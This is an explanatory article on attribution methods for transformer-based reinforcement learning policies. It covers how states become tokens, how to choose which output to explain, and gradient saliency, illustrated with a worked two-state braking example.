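# Attributing the actions of transformer policies to state tokens and state features

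## How a transformer policy turns a sequence of states into an action

A policy is a rule that takes what an agent has observed and returns its next action. In many robots, driving systems and game-playing programs, the policy is now a transformer, the type of neural network also used in large language models. Its input is the sequence of states the agent has passed through, often with its past actions and a target total reward. Training sets the network's parameters, often millions of them, and nobody can tell from the parameters alone why a car braked or a robot arm let go of a cup.

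Attribution methods give each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for how much it bears on one chosen action. An engineer can use the scores to check whether a car brakes because of the pedestrian in front of it or because of something that merely tends to appear in the same scenes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists healthcare, autonomous driving and finance as fields where a policy that nobody can explain may be unsuitable.

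In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each time step, it is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. A feature might be a speed, a joint angle or a blood pressure. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, and a stochastic policy maps it to a probability for every action. The agent's sensors often give it only part of the state, called an observation. Attribution can only score what the policy receives, so "state" below means either the full state or an observation.

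### From states to tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network represents it by an embedding, a learned vector of numbers. A transformer policy also needs a way to turn states into vectors. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses fixed records of past episodes and no new trials in the environment. They treated each episode as a sequence and had the network learn to predict the actions in it, much as a language model predicts words.

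Every time step supplies three tokens, in this order: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go at step t is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

During training, the return-to-go is calculated from the recorded rewards. When the policy runs, the future rewards do not exist yet, so the user sets a target at the start and the program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. With a target of 100 and a first reward of 3, the second return-to-go is 97. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that it was highly correlated with the return the agent earned on every task. The policy's action therefore depends on the user's target as well as on the states, and scores for the states alone would omit the target's influence.

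The network takes in the last K time steps as 3K tokens. For Atari games, Chen and colleagues set K to 30, or 50 for Pong, so the input was 90 or 150 tokens long.

These raw inputs differ in size. A return-to-go is one number, while a state may hold a dozen. A separate linear layer for each type brings them to a common length d. For a state with n features the embedding is

e_t = W s_t + b + p_t

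Here e_t is the state token, s_t is the list of feature values, W is a learned matrix with d rows and n columns, b is a learned offset, and p_t is the time embedding, a learned vector for time step t. All three tokens of one time step share the same p_t, whereas a language model normally has a separate vector for each position in the sequence.

In the product W s_t, each feature multiplies its own column of W. The token e_t is the sum of these scaled columns plus b and p_t. Each coordinate of e_t can therefore mix several features, and in general no coordinate depends on speed alone. When every feature is zero, the token equals b + p_t.

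The code that Chen and colleagues released for simulated robots adds one step before this formula and one after it. Before the embedding, the code subtracts each feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of zero means "average", not "absent". After the embedding, a layer normalisation shifts and rescales the whole vector. Both steps can distort feature scores. The formula does not apply to Atari, because a convolutional network, a type designed for images, turns a stack of four game frames into the state token, and the raw features are pixels.

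Features can also overlap. In one task in the same code, a simulated arm reaches for a target. The state includes the coordinates of the fingertip, the coordinates of the target and the difference between the two, which follows from the other values. A policy could use either the difference or the separate coordinates and move the arm in the same way.

### From tokens to an action

The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position, learned linear maps turn the vector there into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the network takes the dot product of i's query with the key at position j. The result is the attention logit, a measure of how well the two match. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that add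 up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

z_i = Σ a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m)

Both sums run only over positions up to and including i. This makes the attention causal, meaning that later positions cannot affect position i. Standard implementations also divide the dot product by the square root of the key's dimension, which keeps the logits from becoming too large.

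A full network repeats the operation many times. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a series of additions. Several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, add their outputs to the vector already at a position. A small feedforward network then processes that position separately and adds its own output. A typical policy is small compared with language models. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.models.decision_transformer*, a library version of a later variant, defaults to 256 numbers per token and four layers with four heads each.

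After the first layer, the vector at a state's position contains information from earlier tokens as well as from that state. Token scores normally refer to the input tokens, before this mixing.

A linear layer takes the last transformer layer's vector at the latest state token and turns it into an action, either as a list of continuous values such as joint torques or as one score for each available move. Because of the causal restriction, the result depends on at most K returns-to-go, K states and the K − 1 actions before the current one. Chen and colleagues' description and released code both use the vector at the state position, as does the PyTorch version, but their printed pseudocode uses the vectors at the action positions, which could confuse anyone who reimplements the model.

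Newer designs have changed what the sequence holds. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two successive returns-to-go differ by exactly one reward, so the older ones add only past rewards to what the latest one gives. Under the standard theory of partly observed environments, past rewards don't help once the observations and actions are known. The paper's model therefore keeps 2K tokens and uses only the latest return-to-go to adjust the final vector. It outperforms the original Decision Transformer on standard benchmarks. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), from the same group, allows that a sudden change in reward can mark an important event that the states don't show, and one variant of its model blends the returns-to-go into the state tokens before the transformer runs. A state token's score in that variant also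 covers the target return, so anyone comparing scores across models has to check what each token contains.

### Objects, image patches and words

A token can represent a single object or route segment instead of a whole moment in time. In the driving planner *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), each token is one nearby vehicle or one segment of the route, with six attributes such as position, orientation and speed. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adds pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. Token scores in these planners apply to objects within one scene.

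Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on networks already trained on images and text. In the standard form described in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policy takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own body state, and outputs a chunk of several future actions. As *ActPrune* (2026) describes, the policy divides each camera view into a grid of non-overlapping patches, and an encoder turns the patches into visual tokens. The instruction becomes word tokens, as in a language model. The policy in *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) also turns the robot's joint angles and hand pose into tokens. A single patch means little on its own, which is one reason researchers who study such policies by random masking, as in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), hide whole regions of the image at a time.

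These policies also differ in how much of the past they receive. The robot policy OpenVLA takes only the current image and the instruction (*Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, 2026), so there is no past state to score. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) examines navigation models that have a visual memory. At each step, these models receive the instruction and an evenly spaced sample of the images seen so far.

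### Token-level and feature-level attribution

Post-hoc attribution is applied to a trained policy without changing it. The method uses the policy's inputs and outputs and, in some cases, its gradients or attention weights. Saulières contrasts post-hoc explanations with intrinsic ones, where the policy has a built-in readable form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. A transformer policy does not have a readable form of this kind.

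Attribution explains a single number, called the target score. A policy may output a steering angle, a list of probabilities or a planned path, so the analyst first computes the target score from that output. Token-level attribution then gives each token one score, showing which past states, vehicles or image patches are relevant to the target score. Feature-level attribution gives a score to each feature within each token. For 20 past states with 10 features each, token-level attribution gives 20 scores and feature-level attribution gives 200.

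Terminology varies across the literature. Cheng and colleagues use "state-level" for methods that find the time steps most critical to the agent's performance over a whole episode, whereas token-level attribution concerns a single action. For example, a state in which the agent made a fatal mistake is critical to the episode but may have almost no influence on the agent's action fifty steps later.

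Many methods don't directly produce scores for either tokens or state features. As Ferrando and colleagues explain for language models, a gradient method gives one number for every coordinate of every embedding, and researchers usually combine these into one score per token, for example by taking the length of the gradient vector. To score the features of a Decision Transformer state, the analyst has to trace the attribution back through W to s_t, where each entry is a named quantity.

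Token and feature scores can disagree, partly because of how feature scores are added up. Suppose that within one token, the speed raises the target score by 3 and the distance to the next car lowers it by 3. The token's total is then zero, although both features matter. If the method adds absolute values instead, the token gets a 6 and may rank highest.

A token also contains terms that belong to no feature. The offset b and the time embedding p_t are present whatever the state is, and the token takes a share of the attention weights just by being in the sequence. Deleting a token can therefore have a different effect from setting its features to zero. Features can also interact. If speed matters only when there is an obstacle, the token may have a clear total effect with no single correct way to divide it between the two features.

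*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) found that most saliency methods, which score inputs by their influence on a prediction, identified the informative time steps but not the important features within them. It proposes scoring time steps and features separately. The procedure first masks each time step in turn and records the total change in the saliency values. Within the steps that pass a threshold, it then masks each feature and does the same. The final score is the product of the two results. Combined with plain gradients, this procedure beat the other methods on every metric in the benchmark. The tests used time-series models rather than policies, but a sequence of states also has features within time steps, so a method that finds the right state may not find the right feature.

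One way to avoid the problem is to give every feature its own token. The Trajectory Transformer, the model in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), discretizes each dimension of the state and the action and makes each one a separate token. The score of a state token is then also the score of a single feature. This makes the sequence longer. A state with 10 features and an action with 3 take 14 tokens per time step, including one for the reward, compared with 3 in the Decision Transformer. Attribution for robot policies often mixes token scores and feature scores. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) displays relevance over regions of the camera image, for each token of the prompt and for each individual input from the robot's body.

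### The two-state example

A policy small enough to calculate by hand lets us compare the methods on the same numbers. The example policy controls a car and has two possible actions, brake and continue. It receives two states, the previous one and the current one, each with two features. Feature x is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 otherwise, and feature y is the car's speed, scaled so that its current speed is 1. The previous state is (0, 1) and the current state is (1, 1), so an obstacle has appeared and the speed has not changed.

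The policy consists of one attention step with one head. Its query does not depend on the states, and each token's attention logit is x ln 3. Since exp(x ln 3) equals 3^x, a state with an obstacle gets three times the weight of a state without one. Each token's value is 4x + 2y.

| State | x | y | Logit | Exponentiated logit | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
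| Current | 1 | 1 | ln 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 6 |

The target score F is the policy's score for braking minus its score for continuing, so the car brakes when F is positive. It equals the attention-weighted sum of the values:

F = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5

For any other pair of states, with the subscripts p for previous and c for current, the same policy gives

F = [3^(x_p) (4x_p + 2y_p) + 3^(x_c) (4x_c + 2y_c)] / [3^(x_p) + 3^(x_c)]

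In this formula, the obstacle feature affects both a state's weight and its value, while speed affects only the value. The formula also accepts inputs such as x = 0.5, which no real state could have, since an obstacle is either there or not.

The example leaves out the return-to-go, the past actions, the normalisation and the time embedding. Without a time embedding, F stays at 5 if the two states swap places. A state with both features at zero is still a token in this policy. Its value is 0, but its exponentiated logit is 1, so it takes weight away from the other state.

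## Choosing which output to explain

In the two-state example, the target score F is the braking score minus the continuing score. An analyst could instead explain the braking score alone, or the probability of braking, and would get different attribution scores for the same policy and states. Each target score corresponds to a different question about the policy, so the analyst needs to choose one before choosing an attribution method. Published work often leaves the target score unclear. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods generally do not distinguish between explaining a model's raw scores and explaining its probabilities.

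### Logits, differences and probabilities

A policy with discrete actions computes one raw score, or logit, for each action. These output logits are separate from the attention logits inside the network, but a softmax turns both into probabilities. Adding the same amount t to every output logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if t depends on the input, because every exponential is multiplied by exp(t) and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

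The two-state policy shows why, because its definition fixes only F, the braking logit minus the continuing logit. The braking and continuing logits could be F and 0, or they could be 0 and −F. Both versions brake with the same probability in every situation, but the braking logit depends on the obstacle and the speed only in the first. In the second it is constant, so every feature gets a score of zero.

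*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier altered so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of its last feature map, while its probabilities stay the same. The test used Grad-CAM, a gradient method that draws heatmaps, to locate a football in a picture. The alteration changed the heatmaps for the logits but not those for the probabilities.

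Ordinary training does not include such sabotage, and single-logit gradients often do highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also reflects how typical the input is of its class. In their experiments, training that strengthened this link made the gradients more structured, and training that weakened it made them less so. If they are right, a map for the braking logit may partly show what braking scenes usually look like rather than why the policy prefers braking here.

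A difference between two logits removes the problem, because t cancels. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and explaining it shows why the policy favors one action over the other. With more than two actions, the analyst has to pick the alternative. For a car that can brake, continue or steer left, the obstacle may explain why the policy favors braking over continuing, while traffic in the left lane explains why it favors braking over steering. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal activations between runs of a language model, warns that a difference can rise either because one answer gained or because the other lost. With three or more actions, looking at both probabilities helps to tell these cases apart. If no single alternative stands out, the analyst can compare an action of probability p with all the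 others together by using its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With two actions, the log-odds of braking equal F.

Probabilities have a different weakness. In the two-state example, the probability of braking is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−F))

At F = 5, the probability p is 0.993. Its slope with respect to F is p(1 − p), or 0.0066, compared with 0.25 when F = 0 and the policy is undecided. A gradient method applied to the probability therefore gives scores about 38 times smaller for the confident decision, which can make it look as if nothing in the input mattered. The table shows the effect of larger changes, setting one feature at a time to zero.

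| Input | F | Change in F | Braking probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | | 0.993 | |
| No obstacle in current state | 2 | −3 | 0.881 | −0.113 |
| Current speed 0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.971 | −0.023 |
| Previous speed 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.989 | −0.004 |

The obstacle matters six times as much as the previous speed when measured by F, and about 26 times as much when measured by probability. Extra evidence for braking would barely change the probability, since doubling F to 10 would raise it by less than 0.007.

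Gradients are affected less. With two actions, every gradient of p is the matching gradient of F multiplied by the same 0.0066, so the ranking of features within one decision does not change. But when an analyst compares decisions or averages over an episode, the few decisions where the two actions have similar probabilities dominate the result.

Taking the logarithm of the probability does not help much, because the slope of log p with respect to F is 1 − p, which is 0.0067 here. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a study of how training documents influence language models, derives the same factor and shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish in this way. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried log-probabilities on image classifiers and saw few noticeable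 differences from plain probabilities. This is expected for a single gradient, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p.

Researchers disagree mostly about whether to explain probabilities or single logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, because training compares the probabilities with the correct answers, and the gradient of one class's probability captures an input's whole effect on the training loss. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits partly to avoid vanishing gradients. A logit difference is the better default because it has neither the arbitrary constant of single logits nor the saturation of probabilities. The worked example keeps F as its target score.

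Probabilities are still useful for some questions. If a stochastic policy brakes 99.3% of the time, a low slope in the braking probability correctly shows that small changes in the input would barely alter how often it brakes. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, adds that probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

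The choice of output can change which tokens look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) swapped activations in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. It used a ratio to measure how strongly the effect concentrated on the last token of the sentence's subject. The ratio was 4.33 when the output was probability and 1.22 when it was the logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

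### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a joint torque is already a number, so it can serve directly as the target score. If the policy is stochastic, any exact value generally has a probability of zero, so *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains the mean action. For a policy that balances a pendulum, this means explaining how the pendulum's angular velocity affects the expected torque. This target keeps its sign, so the scores show whether a feature raises or lowers the torque.

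An action with many coordinates needs a different target if the analyst wants one score for the whole action. A natural measure of change is the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after a change to the input. It is the average of the log-ratio of the two densities, taken over actions from the original distribution. Suppose that both distributions are Gaussian, with means μ and μ′ and the same fixed variance σ² in every coordinate. The constants in the densities cancel, which leaves

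KL = E[ ‖a − μ′‖² − ‖a − μ‖² ] / 2σ²

For an action with d coordinates, the average squared distance from a to its own mean μ is dσ². The average squared distance to μ′ is dσ² + ‖μ − μ′‖². Subtracting one from the other gives

KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / 2σ²

Since σ is fixed, ranking inputs by the squared change in the mean action is the same as ranking them by KL divergence. *Embodied Interpretability* uses this result to justify its Interventional Significance Score, which measures the squared change in the action when random image regions are hidden.

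The squared change has no sign, and its slope at the original input is always zero, so gradient methods must use the action itself as their target. The squared change also depends on units. The robot policy in *Embodied Interpretability* outputs seven joint angles and a gripper command, and the sum gives equal weight to a one-unit change in any of them. The derivation assumes that the actions have been rescaled to make this reasonable.

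A more serious failure occurs when there are two good actions. Suppose a car can steer left (−1) or right (+1) around an obstacle, and the policy chooses each half the time. The mean is 0, which would steer the car into the obstacle. If hiding the obstacle's token makes the policy drive straight ahead, the mean is still 0. The squared change is therefore zero and the obstacle gets no credit, although it is the only reason the car swerves. If each option has a standard deviation of 0.1, the true KL divergence is about 49.

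Comparing sampled actions causes the opposite error. Two runs on the same input may give −1 and +1, a squared difference of 4. Fixing the random seed removes this difference, but the scores then apply to one sample, not to the policy as a whole.

*Embodied Interpretability* acknowledges that its derivation needs a policy with one dominant course of action, and plots the robot hand's paths in four tasks to support that assumption. However, its experiments use π0.5, which generates actions by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into an action and can represent several separate courses of action. The fixed-variance Gaussian is therefore an idealisation of that policy. Anyone using squared action error should first sample several actions from the same input and check whether they form one cluster.

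### Sequences of action tokens

Some policies write their actions as text, one token at a time. For navigation models of this kind, Makowski and colleagues use the mean log-probability of the generated tokens:

F_seq = (1/n) Σ log p(y_j | input, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

The model produced the tokens y_1 to y_n for the original input, and they stay fixed while the input changes. F_seq therefore measures how strongly the model still supports its original answer. Dividing by n stops answers from getting larger totals just because they are long.

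The mean log-probability saturates too. Suppose an answer has four tokens. Three are punctuation or fixed wording with a probability of almost 1, and the fourth is a direction with a probability of 0.6. With respect to each token's own log-odds, the slope of F_seq is (1 − 0.6) / 4 = 0.1 for the direction and close to zero for the rest. This is convenient because the scores then concern the direction. But if the direction's probability is also close to 1, all the gradients shrink.

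Makowski and colleagues also use a target based on movement. They run the original and altered action sequences, then average the squared difference in position plus a weighted difference in heading over the steps. Different wording that leads to the same movement gives an error of zero, even though the log-probability may change considerably. The error can also stay at zero until an action flips, so it can miss a drop in the policy's confidence. It therefore suits questions about where the robot goes, while log-probability is better for measuring the model's confidence in its answer.

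### What the agent does, what it obtains and what it predicts

All the targets so far concern the agent's action, but an analyst may also want to explain the return, the total reward that follows. Beechey and colleagues separate three targets: behaviour (the action or its probability), outcome (the return the agent actually obtains) and prediction (an estimate of that return). They score features with Shapley values, which average how much the target changes when a feature becomes known.

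*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a road sign to introduce the argument for explaining an agent's actions separately from its performance. The agent reaches a junction where left and right are equally good, and it turns left if it sees a sign and right otherwise. The sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to how well the agent does.

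The 2025 framework gives a similar example with numbers. A car passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. At the first, both turns lead to the goal and the routes are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each action subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance receive equal scores in every case, because either one is enough to identify the junction.

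| Target | Score of each feature, first junction | Score of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return obtained | 0 | 2.5 |
| Return predicted | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the car turns correctly at the second junction half the time, so its expected return falls from 9 to 4. The attribution divides this difference of 5 between the two features. At the first junction, both features receive zero because a random turn still earns 8. For the predicted return, an observer who knows neither feature expects the average of 8.5. Learning that the car is at the first junction lowers this expectation to 8, and the attribution divides the decrease of 0.5 between the features.

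Treating an explanation of the predicted return as an explanation of the return obtained can make a feature seem more or less important than it is. In one of the 2023 paper's gridworlds, the best move is north in every state, so hiding the agent's coordinates changes neither its action nor its return. But the y coordinate's Shapley value for the optimal value function, which gives the expected return under the best policy, is −0.5 in the starting row, because knowing the row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. In noughts and crosses, optimal play against a perfect opponent always ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and all nine squares get a Shapley value of zero. Yet in the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the agent loses unless it blocks the opponent's line. When they explain the return obtained, the opponent's two marks get the highest scores.

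Attributions for the three targets also differ in Taxi, a standard test environment where an agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state analysed with the 2025 framework, the taxi is heading south to collect the passenger. The passenger's location contributes most to the action, and the taxi's x and y coordinates contribute about equally. For the return obtained, x contributes more than y. For the predicted return, y and the passenger's location both have negative scores, since the taxi is not yet in the passenger's row and the passenger is still waiting. The destination has a small negative score for the action. Beechey and colleagues suggest that knowing the destination without knowing the passenger's location could lead the agent to drive there too early. Once the passenger is on board, the destination becomes one of the two main contributors to both the action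 and the return obtained.

The 2023 paper also discussed Taxi, but it accidentally swapped the scores for x and y and still gave a plausible explanation for the result. The 2025 paper corrects the mistake and recommends testing such explanations before relying on them.

For a Decision Transformer, behaviour is the easiest output to explain, because the model outputs actions and no estimate of the return. The user supplies the return-to-go, so its attribution score shows how the requested return affects the action, not the policy's expected return. Explaining the return obtained is harder. In the 2025 framework, the analyst hides features whenever the agent visits the state in question, lets it act normally everywhere else, and estimates the resulting return. That usually requires a simulator or new trials, which may not be available for a policy trained on fixed records, such as hospital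 data.

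## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency scores each input by the slope of the target score with respect to that input. For feature k of state t, the score is

g_(t,k) = ∂F / ∂s_(t,k)

If the feature rises by a very small amount δ and everything else stays fixed, F changes by about g_(t,k) × δ. A large gradient means the policy's preference is sensitive to the feature near the current input. A larger change in the feature may have a quite different effect.

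Neural network software computes gradients by backpropagation, which training also uses. A forward pass computes F and stores the intermediate results. A backward pass then applies the chain rule to each operation in turn, from F back to the inputs, which gives the slopes for all the inputs at once. For 20 states with 10 features each, changing one feature at a time would take 200 extra runs, while the gradient takes one backward pass. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, timed an example on a language model at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. They saved time by computing slopes only for the inputs and not for the model's parameters. The method needs access to the network, so it does not work on a policy that returns only its actions.

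### Gradients in the two-state example

For a state i with weight a_i and value v_i, differentiating the example's formula for F gives

∂F/∂y_i = 2a_i

∂F/∂x_i = 4a_i + a_i ln 3 × (v_i − F)

The term 4a_i is the effect through the token's value. The other term comes from the shift in attention. Raising x_i moves weight towards state i, which increases F only if that state's value is above F, the current average.

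| Input | Through value | Through attention | Gradient | Feature value | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current x | 3 | 0.824 | 3.824 | 1 | 3.824 |
| Current y | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Previous x | 1 | −0.824 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two effects nearly cancel for the previous state's x. Adding a small obstacle signal to the previous state would increase that state's value, but it would also shift attention to that state, whose value is only 2.

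### One score per token

There are three common ways to reduce a token's gradient entries, whether for features or for embedding coordinates, to one score:

- The L1 norm adds their absolute values.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the input's own value and adds the products, keeping their signs.

| Token score | Current state | Previous state |
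|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 5.324 | 0.676 |
| L2 norm | 4.108 | 0.530 |
| Gradient times input | 5.324 | 0.5 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the steepest slope of F for a small step of fixed length in any direction. The L1 norm is the steepest slope when every entry may change by up to the same small amount. Both norms ignore the feature's value and discard the gradient's sign, so a state that counts against braking can score as high as one that counts for it. Gradient times input keeps the sign, but positive and negative products can cancel within a token, and a feature with value zero always gets a score of zero. This is why the previous x adds nothing to the total although its gradient is 0.176.

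*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for both speeds in the example because F is linear in speed. For the current obstacle, the estimate is 3.824, but removing the obstacle lowers F by 3.

Whether gradient saliency finds the important tokens can depend on how each token's gradient is reduced to a single score. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words in training texts so that the words determined the correct label. They confirmed that the trained classifiers relied on these words, then checked how often each method ranked them at the top. For the transformer BERT, the L2 norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine settings and 0.87 in the worst. The plain average of the gradient's entries, in which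 opposite signs cancel, reached only 0.34 to 0.46, and gradient times input reached 0.29 to 0.59. For LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, gradient times input was better than the norms in most settings. The norms are therefore a sensible first choice for finding influential tokens in a transformer policy. The results for gradient times input may not carry over to physical features, though, because these sometimes have a natural zero and word embeddings don't.

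### Why the products do not add up to F

The scores from gradient times input total 5.824, but F is 5. The excess of 0.824 is the attention term for the current obstacle. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that attention generally causes such a mismatch, because the inputs affect both the values and the weights that multiply them. The mismatch depends on the covariance between attention logits and values. In the two-state example, where the query is fixed, it equals this covariance exactly:

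0.25 × 0 × (2 − 5) + 0.75 × ln 3 × (6 − 5) = 0.824

If the analyst treats the attention weights as constants, the scores become 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5. This modified gradient belongs to the relevance propagation methods covered later.

Layer normalisation causes a different error. Multiplying a vector by 1.01 leaves its normalised version practically unchanged, so the slope in that direction is almost zero. Gradient times input, summed over the vector's coordinates, measures this slope, so Ali and colleagues show that the sum is also almost zero. The released Decision Transformer code normalises each token straight after the embedding, so multiplying the gradient by the token before this step would give every token a score near zero, however much it mattered. The analyst should use the normalised token instead. Ali and colleagues treat both the attention weights and the normalisation's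 divisor as constants. This version beat ordinary gradient times input on all nine datasets when they tested adding tokens back in order of relevance.

### Units and zero points

A gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of a feature, so it depends on the feature's units. The current speed of 1 in the two-state example might stand for 20 metres per second. If the policy took speed in metres per second instead, the speed gradient would fall from 1.5 to 0.075. The obstacle would then appear to matter 51 times as much as speed, rather than 2.5 times, although the policy would behave identically.

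Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation in the training data gives the change in F per typical variation, provided that F is roughly linear over that range. For policies that normalise their inputs, like the released Decision Transformer, differentiating with respect to the normalised features already gives gradients on this scale. But this rescaling lowers the scores of rare events. If only 1% of recorded states contain an obstacle, the standard deviation of x is about 0.1 and the current obstacle's score falls to 0.38, below the 0.45 that a speed with a standard deviation of 0.3 would score. For safety features, a range that an engineer chooses may be better than the standard deviation.

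Gradient times input depends on which value of a feature is coded as zero, but not on the feature's unit, because the slope shrinks by the same factor as the value grows. If the same policy instead receives a "road clear" feature, equal to 1 − x, the current value is 0, so the obstacle that makes the car brake scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in images. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. Normalised features similarly score zero when they are at their average.

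### Binary features and saturated units

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in x, but x is always 0 or 1. If the previous state contained an obstacle, both tokens would have the value 6 and F would rise from 5 to 6, almost six times the rise predicted by the gradient of 0.176 for the previous x. Training data never include values such as x = 0.01, so training does not directly control the slope there. The same problem affects categories such as a traffic light's colour or a patient's blood group. For these features, comparing F across the values they can actually take is more informative than a gradient.

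A gradient can also be zero for an input that caused the action. Suppose a unit inside the policy becomes more active as an obstacle gets closer and reaches its maximum at 30 metres. At 10 metres, moving the obstacle by a centimetre doesn't change the unit's activity, so no gradient passes through it, even though the car is braking because of the obstacle. Smilkov and colleagues describe such a feature as having a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. Using a logit difference avoids the saturation of action probabilities, but units inside the network can still saturate. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) addresses this internal saturation by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, so a contribution can pass through even where the gradient is zero. Path methods, covered in the next section, combine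 gradients taken along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradients of deep networks can change sharply between inputs that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small to see and followed the slopes for one pixel. The slopes changed substantially, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the input:

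SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ ∇F(s + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the input's range usually worked well for images, and that the saliency maps changed little after 50 samples. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. State features have different ranges, so each needs its own σ.

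For text, *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) adds noise to the token embeddings, takes the L2 norm of each gradient and averages the norms. This removes less of the fluctuation than averaging the gradients before taking the norm. If a gradient alternates between +10 and −10, its average is 0 but its average norm is 10.

SmoothGrad does not solve the problem of binary features. Adding noise with σ = 0.2 to only the previous x raises its score from 0.176 to about 0.21, still far below the change of 1 that a real obstacle would cause. The noisy copies may also be impossible states, such as one whose fingertip position does not match its joint angles.

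Researchers still disagree about what causes the noise in saliency maps. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) argues that the usual explanations, saturation and jumps in the gradient, were never properly tested, and attributes the noise to irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether the noise reflects the model or the saliency method.

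Some of the roughness in a policy's gradients reflects how the policy actually behaves. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning adds random noise to a policy's actions for exploration, and that the policy tends to fit these fast-changing signals and produce jittery control. A steep gradient in such a policy can correctly indicate that a tiny change in a joint angle would jerk the motor, so an engineer looking for the cause of the jitter should also check the unsmoothed gradients.

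### Outputs that are vectors

A robot's action may have seven or more coordinates, each with its own gradient. Together these gradients form the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per action coordinate and one column per input. Computing the full Jacobian generally takes one backward pass per coordinate, but a score for a chosen combination of coordinates takes only one pass.

Jacobian Scopes apply this idea to the final vector h inside a language model, from which the output layer computes the logits. With J_t as the Jacobian of h with respect to token t, and u as a chosen direction, the token's score is

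‖uᵀJ_t‖₂

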